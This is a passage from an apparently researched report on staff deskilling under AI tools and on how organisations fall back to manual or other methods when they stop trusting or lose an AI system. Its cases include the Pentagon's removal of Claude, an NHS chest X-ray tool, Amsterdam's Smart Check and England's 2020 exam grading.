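Aviation is partly comparable. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes evidence that pilots who rely on automation largely keep their manual flying skills but get worse at diagnosing problems and keeping track of the situation. In their reply to letters about the Polish study, Budzyń and colleagues cite other research in which manual skills also declined. If targeting analysts resemble pilots, they might still operate their equipment well but get worse at noticing when a target record makes no sense.

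An agency could test for loss of skill by giving caseworkers old claims with well-established outcomes to decide without the software. Repeating this each year with different old claims of similar difficulty would show whether experienced staff were getting worse. Testing each year's recruits after the same amount of training would show whether newcomers were learning less.

### What could preserve the skills

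Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and Norwegian studies, told Lenharo that deskilling has no established solution. The main proposals are to have people work regularly without the machine, decide before they see its advice, and keep training in the older method.

**Scheduled work without AI.** *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues, 2025), a letter about the Polish study, recommends periods of routine work or simulation with the AI off. It also recommends that hospitals measure performance with and without AI separately. Bajaj and Sakran propose regular AI-free cases for trainees, similar to the US aviation regulator's advice that pilots sometimes fly by hand.

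If the software works, switching it off so that staff can practise without it can harm patients. In the American veterans' study, a detection device seemed to help doctors find adenomas in about one more patient per 20 colonoscopies. Switching it off one day in ten would therefore mean missing adenomas in about one more patient per 200 colonoscopies. Practising on simulated cases avoids this harm but takes up staff time.

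It is also unclear how well unaided days protect doctors' skills. The Polish software was off for 47% of procedures after its introduction, yet unaided detection still fell. Either something else caused the fall, or frequent unaided work was not enough to prevent it. A hospital would need about 820 unaided colonoscopies in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the detection rate from 28.4% to 22.4%, so it could monitor a department this way but would struggle to monitor an individual doctor.

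A radiologist can record her own reading before the software shows its answer. This gives her practice and lets the hospital measure how well she reads scans without help. Recording a judgement first suits scans and benefit claims better than live colonoscopy, where the software's markers appear during the examination. One drawback is that doctors who have already given an answer are often reluctant to change it.

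Deciding cases alone before comparing answers with the software can use up the time the software was meant to save. Suppose a caseworker takes 10 minutes to assess a claim alone and 4 minutes with software. If she decides alone and then spends a minute comparing answers, each claim takes 11 minutes. Doing this for one claim in ten would raise the average from 4 minutes to 4.7.

de Jong (2026), in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, warns that organisations may prefer faster tools without such steps. People may also learn to answer prompts for reflection automatically, without thinking. Researchers have mostly tested these methods in single sessions, so there is little evidence that they preserve skills for years.

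**Retained training.** In 1998 the US Naval Academy dropped its course in celestial navigation, which is finding a ship's position from the sun and stars. It resumed teaching it in 2015 because of fears that an enemy could disrupt GPS. The US Merchant Marine Academy had never stopped, since its graduates needed the skill for their licence examination, so the country still had people who could teach it.

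Such training takes time from other subjects, and one course does not maintain a skill for a whole career. A licensing examination taken without AI would at least give trainees a reason to learn. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a study of 10,419 competitive programmers, found patterns consistent with the idea that AI-free contests select for people who use AI alongside practice rather than in place of it. The study was observational, so it does not show that such contests make people learn more.

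### Skills that may not be worth keeping

Losing a skill does not always harm patients. The surgeon Nabil Chehade once worried that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open a patient's abdomen if something went wrong. He says in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026) that after 15 or 20 years, better technology had made opening the abdomen unnecessary for many complications. Van de Sande and colleagues argue that doctors who spend less effort looking for polyps may use the effort saved to expose more of the bowel lining or decide what to do next. They consider this harmful only if nobody keeps the skills needed when the machine fails or misleads.

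Chehade's example supports giving up a skill once people have another way to handle the new method's failures. A benefits agency can check its software's multiplication with a second program, so caseworkers do not need to multiply by hand. But the debts Robodebt raised would have been wrong even with perfect arithmetic, so somebody still had to know what the law required.

The skill of reading mammograms without software is harder to give up, because a cancer that the software misses may stay hidden until symptoms appear. Hospitals therefore need some radiologists, though perhaps not all, who can find cancers on their own. A hospital group with 100 radiologists could assign ten of them to read scans regularly without the software. Each of the ten would get far more practice than if all 100 shared those scans. They could check samples of the software's work, but they would be too few to replace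 it if it failed at every hospital on the same day.

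## Returning to traditional methods when trust breaks down

An organisation that stops relying on an AI system still has patients to diagnose, claims to decide or targets to check, so it needs a fallback method. This is often an earlier way of working, now carried out by fewer staff with less practice. How well it works depends largely on how many cases are in doubt and how many the staff can handle by hand.

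### What ends reliance

Organisations can stop relying on an algorithm for reasons that have little to do with its accuracy. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024) examined 40 algorithms that critics wanted abandoned, 24 of which had been. Large audits were highly effective in getting algorithms abandoned, and owners were more likely to respond promptly to highly visible criticism. Oregon's human services department had been piloting a child maltreatment score for four years when it decided to stop, two weeks after an Associated Press story. *To Build or Not to Build?* (2026), a review of about 160 sources, sorts the possible causes of abandonment into six groups: ethical concerns, pressure from people involved or affected, technical difficulties, legal concerns, changes within the organisation, and lack of resources.

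| What ends reliance | Example | Is it evidence of wrong recommendations? |
|---|---|---|
| A visible error | An American eating-disorder charity's chatbot gave users harmful advice | Yes, but not of how common they are |
| An audit | Researchers measured how facial recognition accuracy varied by race and gender, and many organisations later suspended its sale or use | Yes, and it can estimate how common they are |
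| A court ruling | Poland's constitutional court ruled on the legal basis of the job centres' software | Not necessarily |
| Public anger | English students protested against calculated exam grades | Sometimes |
| A dispute with the supplier | The Pentagon ordered the removal of Claude | No |
| An outage | A cyberattack shuts down a hospital's imaging systems | No |

Both works draw on published material, so they probably miss systems that a hospital or agency dropped quietly when a contract ended. *The Fall of an Algorithm* also selected cases with many public documents, which may make press coverage and protest look more decisive than they usually are.

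An organisation's next step should depend on why it stopped relying on the AI. After an outage, a hospital can switch the same software back on and trust it as much as before, but if an audit finds errors, the hospital has to find out which decisions they affected. A single conspicuous error is the hardest to judge, because it may reveal a serious fault or may be one of the few errors that even a good system makes. In the second case, dropping the system would be algorithm aversion.

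### Why doubt spreads from one error to every case

Suppose a hospital's software was wrong in 1% of test cases. The hospital then buys a new model of X-ray machine, which produces 5% of its scans. None of the test scans came from this machine, and the software is wrong about half of them. Its overall error rate is now

0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 50% = 3.45%.

In 10,000 scans, that is 345 errors: 250 in the 500 scans from the new machine and 95 in the other 9,500. If the hospital knows that most of the errors are in the new machine's scans, it can give those 500 to radiologists and keep using the software for the rest. If it knows only that errors have become more common, it has to suspect every scan. A radiologist who rechecks all 10,000 will find about one error per 29 scans, compared with one in two among those from the new machine.

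When software follows written rules, engineers can often trace an error to a particular rule and list every case where it was applied. Robodebt's false debts came from averaging people's annual income, so once the government conceded that this was unlawful, it could identify the debts that relied on averaging. A neural network has no such rule to look up. The explanation it gives for a wrong answer may not be what caused the answer, so engineers cannot rely on that explanation to find other cases with the same fault.

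The hospital can still look for a pattern in the errors. If radiologists recheck 400 scans, they should find about 14 errors, ten of them on scans from the new machine, and they will notice this if they group the errors by machine. But if the software is instead failing on patients with an unusual implant that the hospital doesn't record, nobody could sort the scans into safe and unsafe groups, even after finding hundreds of errors.

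Finding one pattern of errors does not rule out another. Suppose the hospital removes the new machine's scans, rechecks 300 of the others and finds three errors. That is consistent with a 1% error rate, but the true rate could be as high as about 2.6% (the 95% upper bound), so there could still be another, smaller weakness.

Doubt also extends to past decisions and other organisations. The hospital has to find out which earlier patients were scanned on the new machine, and every other hospital using the same software has to check whether it has a similar problem.

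### Choosing a fallback

An organisation can return to full manual work, use a simple rule or score, switch to another opaque model, or suspend the task. The table continues the X-ray example, with assumed error rates across all scans of 5% for radiologists working alone and 8% for a simple rule. The assumed error rates for a replacement model are 1% on ordinary scans and 30% on scans from the new machine.

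| What the hospital does | Errors in 10,000 scans |
|---|---|
| Keeps the faulty software for everything | 345 |
| Returns to full manual work | 500 |
| Uses a simple rule | 800 |
| Switches to another opaque model | 245 |
| Gives only the new machine's scans to radiologists | 120 |
| Suspends the task | None, but 10,000 patients have no result |

Under these assumptions, full manual work would produce more errors than the faulty software. Manual work could still be the better choice if the software's errors were more dangerous or fell mainly on one group of patients. Many organisations could not compare the two error rates, because they never measured how often their staff were wrong before introducing the software. If staff have since lost some of their skill, an old measurement would underestimate their current error rate.

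Manual work has advantages that the table leaves out. A caseworker can explain her reasons to a claimant, and a judge can assess them. The main practical limit is how many cases people can handle.

A simple rule can handle any number of cases, and its faults are easy to see. A hospital that loses its triage software could put patients with certain symptoms at the front of the queue. The rule will miss some urgent cases, but doctors can see which kinds and watch for them. Such a rule is most useful for deciding what people look at first, and the hospital should test it on old cases before it is needed.

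Another opaque model is the only one of the four that might preserve both the speed and the accuracy of the original. But it may have the same weakness, since Kim and colleagues found that different models often share errors. In the example, perhaps neither developer trained its model on scans from the new machine. The hospital would have to test the replacement on the cases that caused the trouble, because good average results would not reveal the problem.

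Suspending the task is reasonable if waiting does little harm. A commander can often postpone a strike on a building, but a hospital cannot delay reading the scan of a patient who is struggling to breathe. If a welfare office stops deciding claims, people go without money for food. It can instead stop using fraud scores, pay claims as they arrive and investigate a random sample, at the risk of paying some fraudulent claims.

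### How a backlog builds

A unit that receives 1,000 cases a day and can handle 400 by hand falls behind by 600 a day. After ten days it has a backlog of 6,000. If the restored machine can handle 1,200 a day, only 200 of those are spare capacity, because 1,000 new cases still arrive. Clearing the backlog therefore takes another 30 days. In general,

days to clear = days without the machine × (arrivals − manual capacity) / (restored capacity − arrivals).

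If the unit takes cases in order of arrival, the longest wait is six days, and the 40,000 cases that arrive over the 40 days wait three days on average. Putting urgent cases first shortens their wait but makes the others wait longer. If 300 of each day's cases are urgent, staff can handle all of them and 100 of the other 700.

Recovery depends heavily on spare capacity. If the restored machine could handle only 1,050 cases a day, the same backlog would take 120 days to clear. If the unit had kept enough staff to handle 700 cases a day by hand, the backlog would have reached 3,000 and cleared in 15 days. An organisation whose machine can handle only the normal workload cannot clear a backlog without extra help.

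The calculation covers only new cases. Suppose the X-ray errors had continued for 30 days before anyone noticed. If every decision from that period is suspect, the unit has 30,000 cases to recheck, which would take its staff 75 days with no new cases. If it can narrow the suspect cases to scans from the new machine, it has 1,500 to recheck, which is less than four days' work. It also has only 50 new cases a day to do by hand, so no backlog develops. Records that identify the affected cases can therefore save more time than a large increase in staff.

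### Removing Claude from the Pentagon's systems

The Pentagon's removal of Claude shows how hard it can be to withdraw a model that people still want to use. Anthropic, which makes Claude, refused to let it be used for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon insisted on using it for any lawful purpose. On 27 February 2026, the day before the war with Iran began, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. He gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase them out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk.

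Many civilian agencies acted on the order right away. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the federal personnel office blocked access immediately. Three days after the order to agencies, the health department told employees to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", which would have been more useful to do beforehand.

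#### How opacity entered the dispute

The official justification for the order relied partly on Claude's opacity. In a memo, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, argued that the military would be operating a black box that was controlled by a hostile company and could contain hidden biases or backdoors. No wrong recommendation had led to the order. The court found no sign that the Pentagon had complained about Claude's performance, and Hegseth had praised its "exquisite capabilities".

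This argument is hard to limit to one company. The government conceded in court that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model, and the evidence showed that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model once the military had installed it. The court concluded that "trust" was the only remaining ground specific to Anthropic, and ruled in August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism.

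The government has some reason to worry, because tests cannot exclude rare behaviour in a model that nobody can fully inspect, so a buyer depends more on the supplier's good faith than it would with readable software. But the buyer then needs some evidence of bad faith, and the court found none that would support a belief in sabotage. In September, a federal appeals court in Washington sided with the government in a parallel case under a different law. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the appeals court held that balancing the risks of new technology was the secretary's responsibility.

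#### What replaced Claude

In March, staff had to do some of Claude's work themselves. An official told Reuters, in a report carried by Air Force Times, that people were searching large datasets manually with tools such as Microsoft Excel. Some staff delayed replacing Claude because they were still using it to build automated workflows, and one agency's chief information officer planned to go slowly in the hope of a settlement. Parts of the Maven Smart System depended on workflows that developers had built with Claude, so Palantir would have to rebuild them.

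Estimates of the time needed varied widely. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said it would take over a month just to begin moving away from the Anthropic products in use in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). One contractor expected recertification, the security approval that a changed system needs, to take months. The head of another contractor said certifying a replacement could take 12 to 18 months.

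The Star's *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026) reports that officials were to remove Anthropic's technology first from systems supporting critical missions such as nuclear weapons and missile defence. CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* reports that only the chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, could grant exemptions. She would consider them for mission-critical work with no viable alternative, and only if the unit submitted a plan to reduce the risk.

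Replacing the model in critical systems first makes sense if it is dangerous, but if it works well and its replacement is untested, that order risks the most disruption to the most important missions. The right order therefore depended on whether officials believed their own risk assessment. Claude's continued use in the war suggests that they considered the immediate danger tolerable.

The deadline slipped from 27 August to 2 September and then to 29 September, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026). Part of the difficulty was finding where Claude was in use, because software companies often build on one another's products and a contractor may not know that an application sends questions to Anthropic. The Air Force Research Laboratory gave its contractors until 1 August to report all uses and another month to remove them.

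Michael told reporters that by 10 September the Pentagon had moved about 90% of the affected work, including everything on Maven, and expected to finish that month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok had replaced Claude on Maven. On 31 August both also joined Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI portal (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). The Pentagon therefore used manual work as a temporary measure and ultimately fell back on other opaque models.

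It is unclear how well the replacements work. Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok far faster than either. In March, a contractor had said that Claude was the best and that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Michael was defending his own policy, the contractor spoke anonymously, and neither gave error rates. The models also changed in the six months between the two statements, so both could have been right.

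Michael also said that relying on one model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, because the supplier might have fallen behind its competitors. Having several models makes it easier to replace one if staff have already tested and certified the others for the same work. It gives less protection against an error that all the models share.

The Pentagon may yet have to consider returning to Claude. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case in October, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects it to agree. In March some military users were already preparing to switch back if the dispute ended. Units that kept their old workflows could switch back faster than those that deleted them, but the effort of keeping them may be wasted.

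### An NHS trust's chest X-ray tool

Withdrawing a tool can relieve staff of work it created as well as take away its help. A British NHS trust with several hospitals stopped using software that sorted chest X-rays by urgency. Two months later, Packer, Dean and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible AI Off-Boarding in Radiology*, surveyed staff and compared the answers with three surveys from before and during the software's use. Only 40 of 187 staff replied.

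| Survey | Agreed that AI benefits patients | Reported a logistical burden |
|---|---|---|
| Before introduction | 71.1% | Not given |
| Early use | 65.5% | 51.7% |
| Late use | 67.9% | 26.4% |
| After withdrawal | 70.0% | 35.0% |

Staff still thought AI benefited patients, so the withdrawal does not seem to have damaged their opinion of it. The reported burden was higher after withdrawal than in late use, but the numbers are too small to show a real increase. The 95% confidence interval for the difference, calculated from the counts, runs from 10 points lower to 28 points higher.

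In their comments, some staff regretted losing the software's clinical value or efficiency, while others were relieved. The software had created emotional work for people dealing with patients whose X-rays it marked for faster action. Packer and colleagues found that the effects differed by role, which a trust could miss if it consulted only the doctors who read the scans.

Only five of the 40 respondents interpreted scans themselves. Two of them were disappointed, and one had come to rely on the tool. Five people are too few to show how much a department depended on it, and the staff who did not reply may have felt differently. The survey measured opinions rather than waiting times or missed diagnoses, so it does not show whether patients were better or worse off.

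### Amsterdam's welfare fraud model

Amsterdam abandoned its model before staff came to depend on it. The city wanted software called Smart Check to select welfare applications for investigation without repeating the discrimination of the national childcare benefits model. According to a 2025 investigation by Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the newspaper *Trouw*, Smart Check used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and earlier benefit claims, and left out nationality, gender and age. Its developers chose a type of model that let them see how each fact affected the score.

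The first version still wrongly flagged migrants more often than other applicants. The developers adjusted the weight of cases in the training data, which reduced this bias in tests. But in a 2023 pilot with real applications, the model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often instead. The city also found that the model did not improve on the caseworkers' own selection, and ended the project that November.

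Caseworkers went back to selecting applications without the model. This was easy because the pilot had been short, so the city still had its staff and procedures. The choice was also clearer than in the X-ray example, since there was no gain in accuracy to weigh against the model's bias.

The old method, in which caseworkers chose whom to investigate, may not have been fairer. Smart Check was trained on the results of past investigations, so its early bias against migrants may have come from those choices. The city could measure the model's bias by running thousands of applications through it. Measuring the bias of dozens of caseworkers would be much harder, because they may each weigh the facts differently and may not know why an application looked suspicious.

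Amsterdam's case also shows that opacity does not explain every failure. The developers could inspect the model but still failed to predict how it would treat new applicants. Inspecting it helped them look for a cause, but only the pilot revealed that the pattern of errors had changed.

### England's exam grades in 2020

When the pandemic forced England to cancel school exams in 2020, the exam regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to set grades. Teachers submitted the grade they thought each student would have achieved and ranked the students in each subject. For larger classes, the algorithm made little use of the teachers' grades. It used the school's recent results and the students' earlier attainment to predict how many students at the school should receive each grade, then assigned the grades in order of rank.

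The algorithm could be accurate for a school as a whole but wrong for an individual student. If it allowed a class of 20 two A grades, the student ranked third could not receive one, however good she was. Students in classes of five or fewer kept the grades their teachers gave them, which tended to be generous. Private schools had more small classes, and their share of top grades rose by more than twice as much as that of comprehensive schools.

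On 13 August, about 39% of A-level grades, which decide university admission, came out lower than the teachers had proposed. Students protested, and four days later the government let them have the teacher's grade unless the calculated one was higher. Ofqual had published its method, but nobody had taken the exams, so there were no results to show which of the lowered grades were wrong. The government could not correct only the faulty grades, and people came to doubt all of them.

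The replacement was quick because the teachers' grades were already on file. It ended the injustice to students whose grades had been lowered because of their school's past results, but the teachers' grades were not accurate either. The share of A-level entries with one of the top two grades rose from about a quarter in 2019 to about 38%. Students could hardly have improved that much in a year without normal teaching. In 2016, Gill Wyness had found that only 16% of university applicants achieved the grades their schools predicted, mostly because the predictions were too high.

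Because of the inflated grades, more students met the conditions of their university offers than the universities had planned for, and students who had taken exams in earlier years had to compete with higher grades. The government had chosen errors that favoured individual students over errors that held some of them back. That choice is defensible, especially when a low grade could lose someone a university place, but it only determined who should bear the errors and did not restore a reliable method, since the traditional one, the exam, was no longer available.

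### What a fallback plan needs

Hospitals already plan for computer failures, and much of that planning also applies when staff can no longer trust an AI system. AuntMinnie's *ARRS* (2026) reports a talk by Ellen Sun, an emergency radiologist at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. She cited a 2015 study in which about 30% of unplanned failures of radiology computer systems lasted 12 hours or more. Her plan has four phases: reducing risks, preparing, responding and recovering. Staff have defined roles and communication channels, practise with regular drills, and meet afterwards to discuss what went wrong.

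Everyone notices an outage, but an untrustworthy machine keeps producing recommendations. Somebody has to decide to stop using it, perhaps while colleagues insist that it is fine.

The plan should therefore state in advance what will trigger that decision. One trigger can be an error count from routine monitoring. An office that checked 400 decisions a month and stopped using the AI if it found nine errors would have about a 93% chance of catching a rise in the error rate from 1% to 3.45%, as in the X-ray example, within the first month. It would also stop needlessly in about 2% of normal months. The office could set a lower trigger for several errors of the same kind, and pause immediately after any error that could kill someone. A court order and the loss of a supplier need their own triggers, because counting errors would not detect them.

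A named person should have the authority to suspend the AI, and a deputy should have it on nights and holidays. Sun noted that radiologists who work after hours are more likely to encounter system failures and have fewer colleagues to help. If only a senior manager can suspend the AI, the radiologist on duty at 3 a.m. may have to keep using it or ignore it without permission. She should be able to pause it, and someone more senior can then decide whether to withdraw it for longer.

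The organisation also needs enough skilled staff to handle the cases that cannot wait. In the backlog example, a unit with 300 urgent cases a day can manage if its staff can process 400 a day manually, but not if they can process only 200. The organisation should decide beforehand which cases come first and what happens to the others. A welfare office might make provisional payments to claimants it cannot assess within a week, then correct the amounts.

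An organisation's records determine how many of its decisions come into doubt. For each decision, it should keep the version of the model, the data the model received, its recommendation and the final decision. The organisation should also know which of its other programs depend on the same model, which may not be obvious when software companies build on one another's products. Sun recommends keeping one central log during the interruption, listing scans, the radiologists who read them, critical findings and when staff told the referring doctor. This can prevent two people from handling the same case while another goes unread.

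In a rehearsal, staff should do the real work without the machine for at least a few hours. They may discover that they can handle only 250 cases a day rather than the 400 in the plan, or that the old forms no longer exist. It is better to find this out on a quiet day, when they can switch the machine back on.

For planned withdrawals, Packer and colleagues propose a three-phase protocol of assessment before withdrawal, a gradual transition, and support afterwards. A hospital could use the assessment to find out who depends on the tool and what extra work it creates, then withdraw the tool from one site at a time, comparing waiting times before continuing. A gradual transition suits an expiring contract, but it would be wrong for a tool that is harming patients.

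Finally, the plan needs conditions for bringing the AI back, because a growing backlog creates pressure to restart it too early. In the X-ray example, the hospital could run the repaired software silently on scans from the new machine while radiologists made the decisions. To show with 95% confidence that the software's error rate on these scans was below about 1%, the hospital would need 300 scans without an error, which would take six days at 50 scans a day. But if radiologists are wrong about 5% of scans, about 15 of their 300 answers will be wrong, so a senior colleague should examine every disagreement before it is counted against the software.

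The hospital could bring the software back in stages. Once checks showed that the fault was limited to the new machine, it could use the software for ordinary scans again, while radiologists kept reading the new machine's scans until the tests were complete. If nobody could find the cause or reliably tell which cases were affected, the hospital would have to retest the software on its full mix of patients, as if it were a new product.
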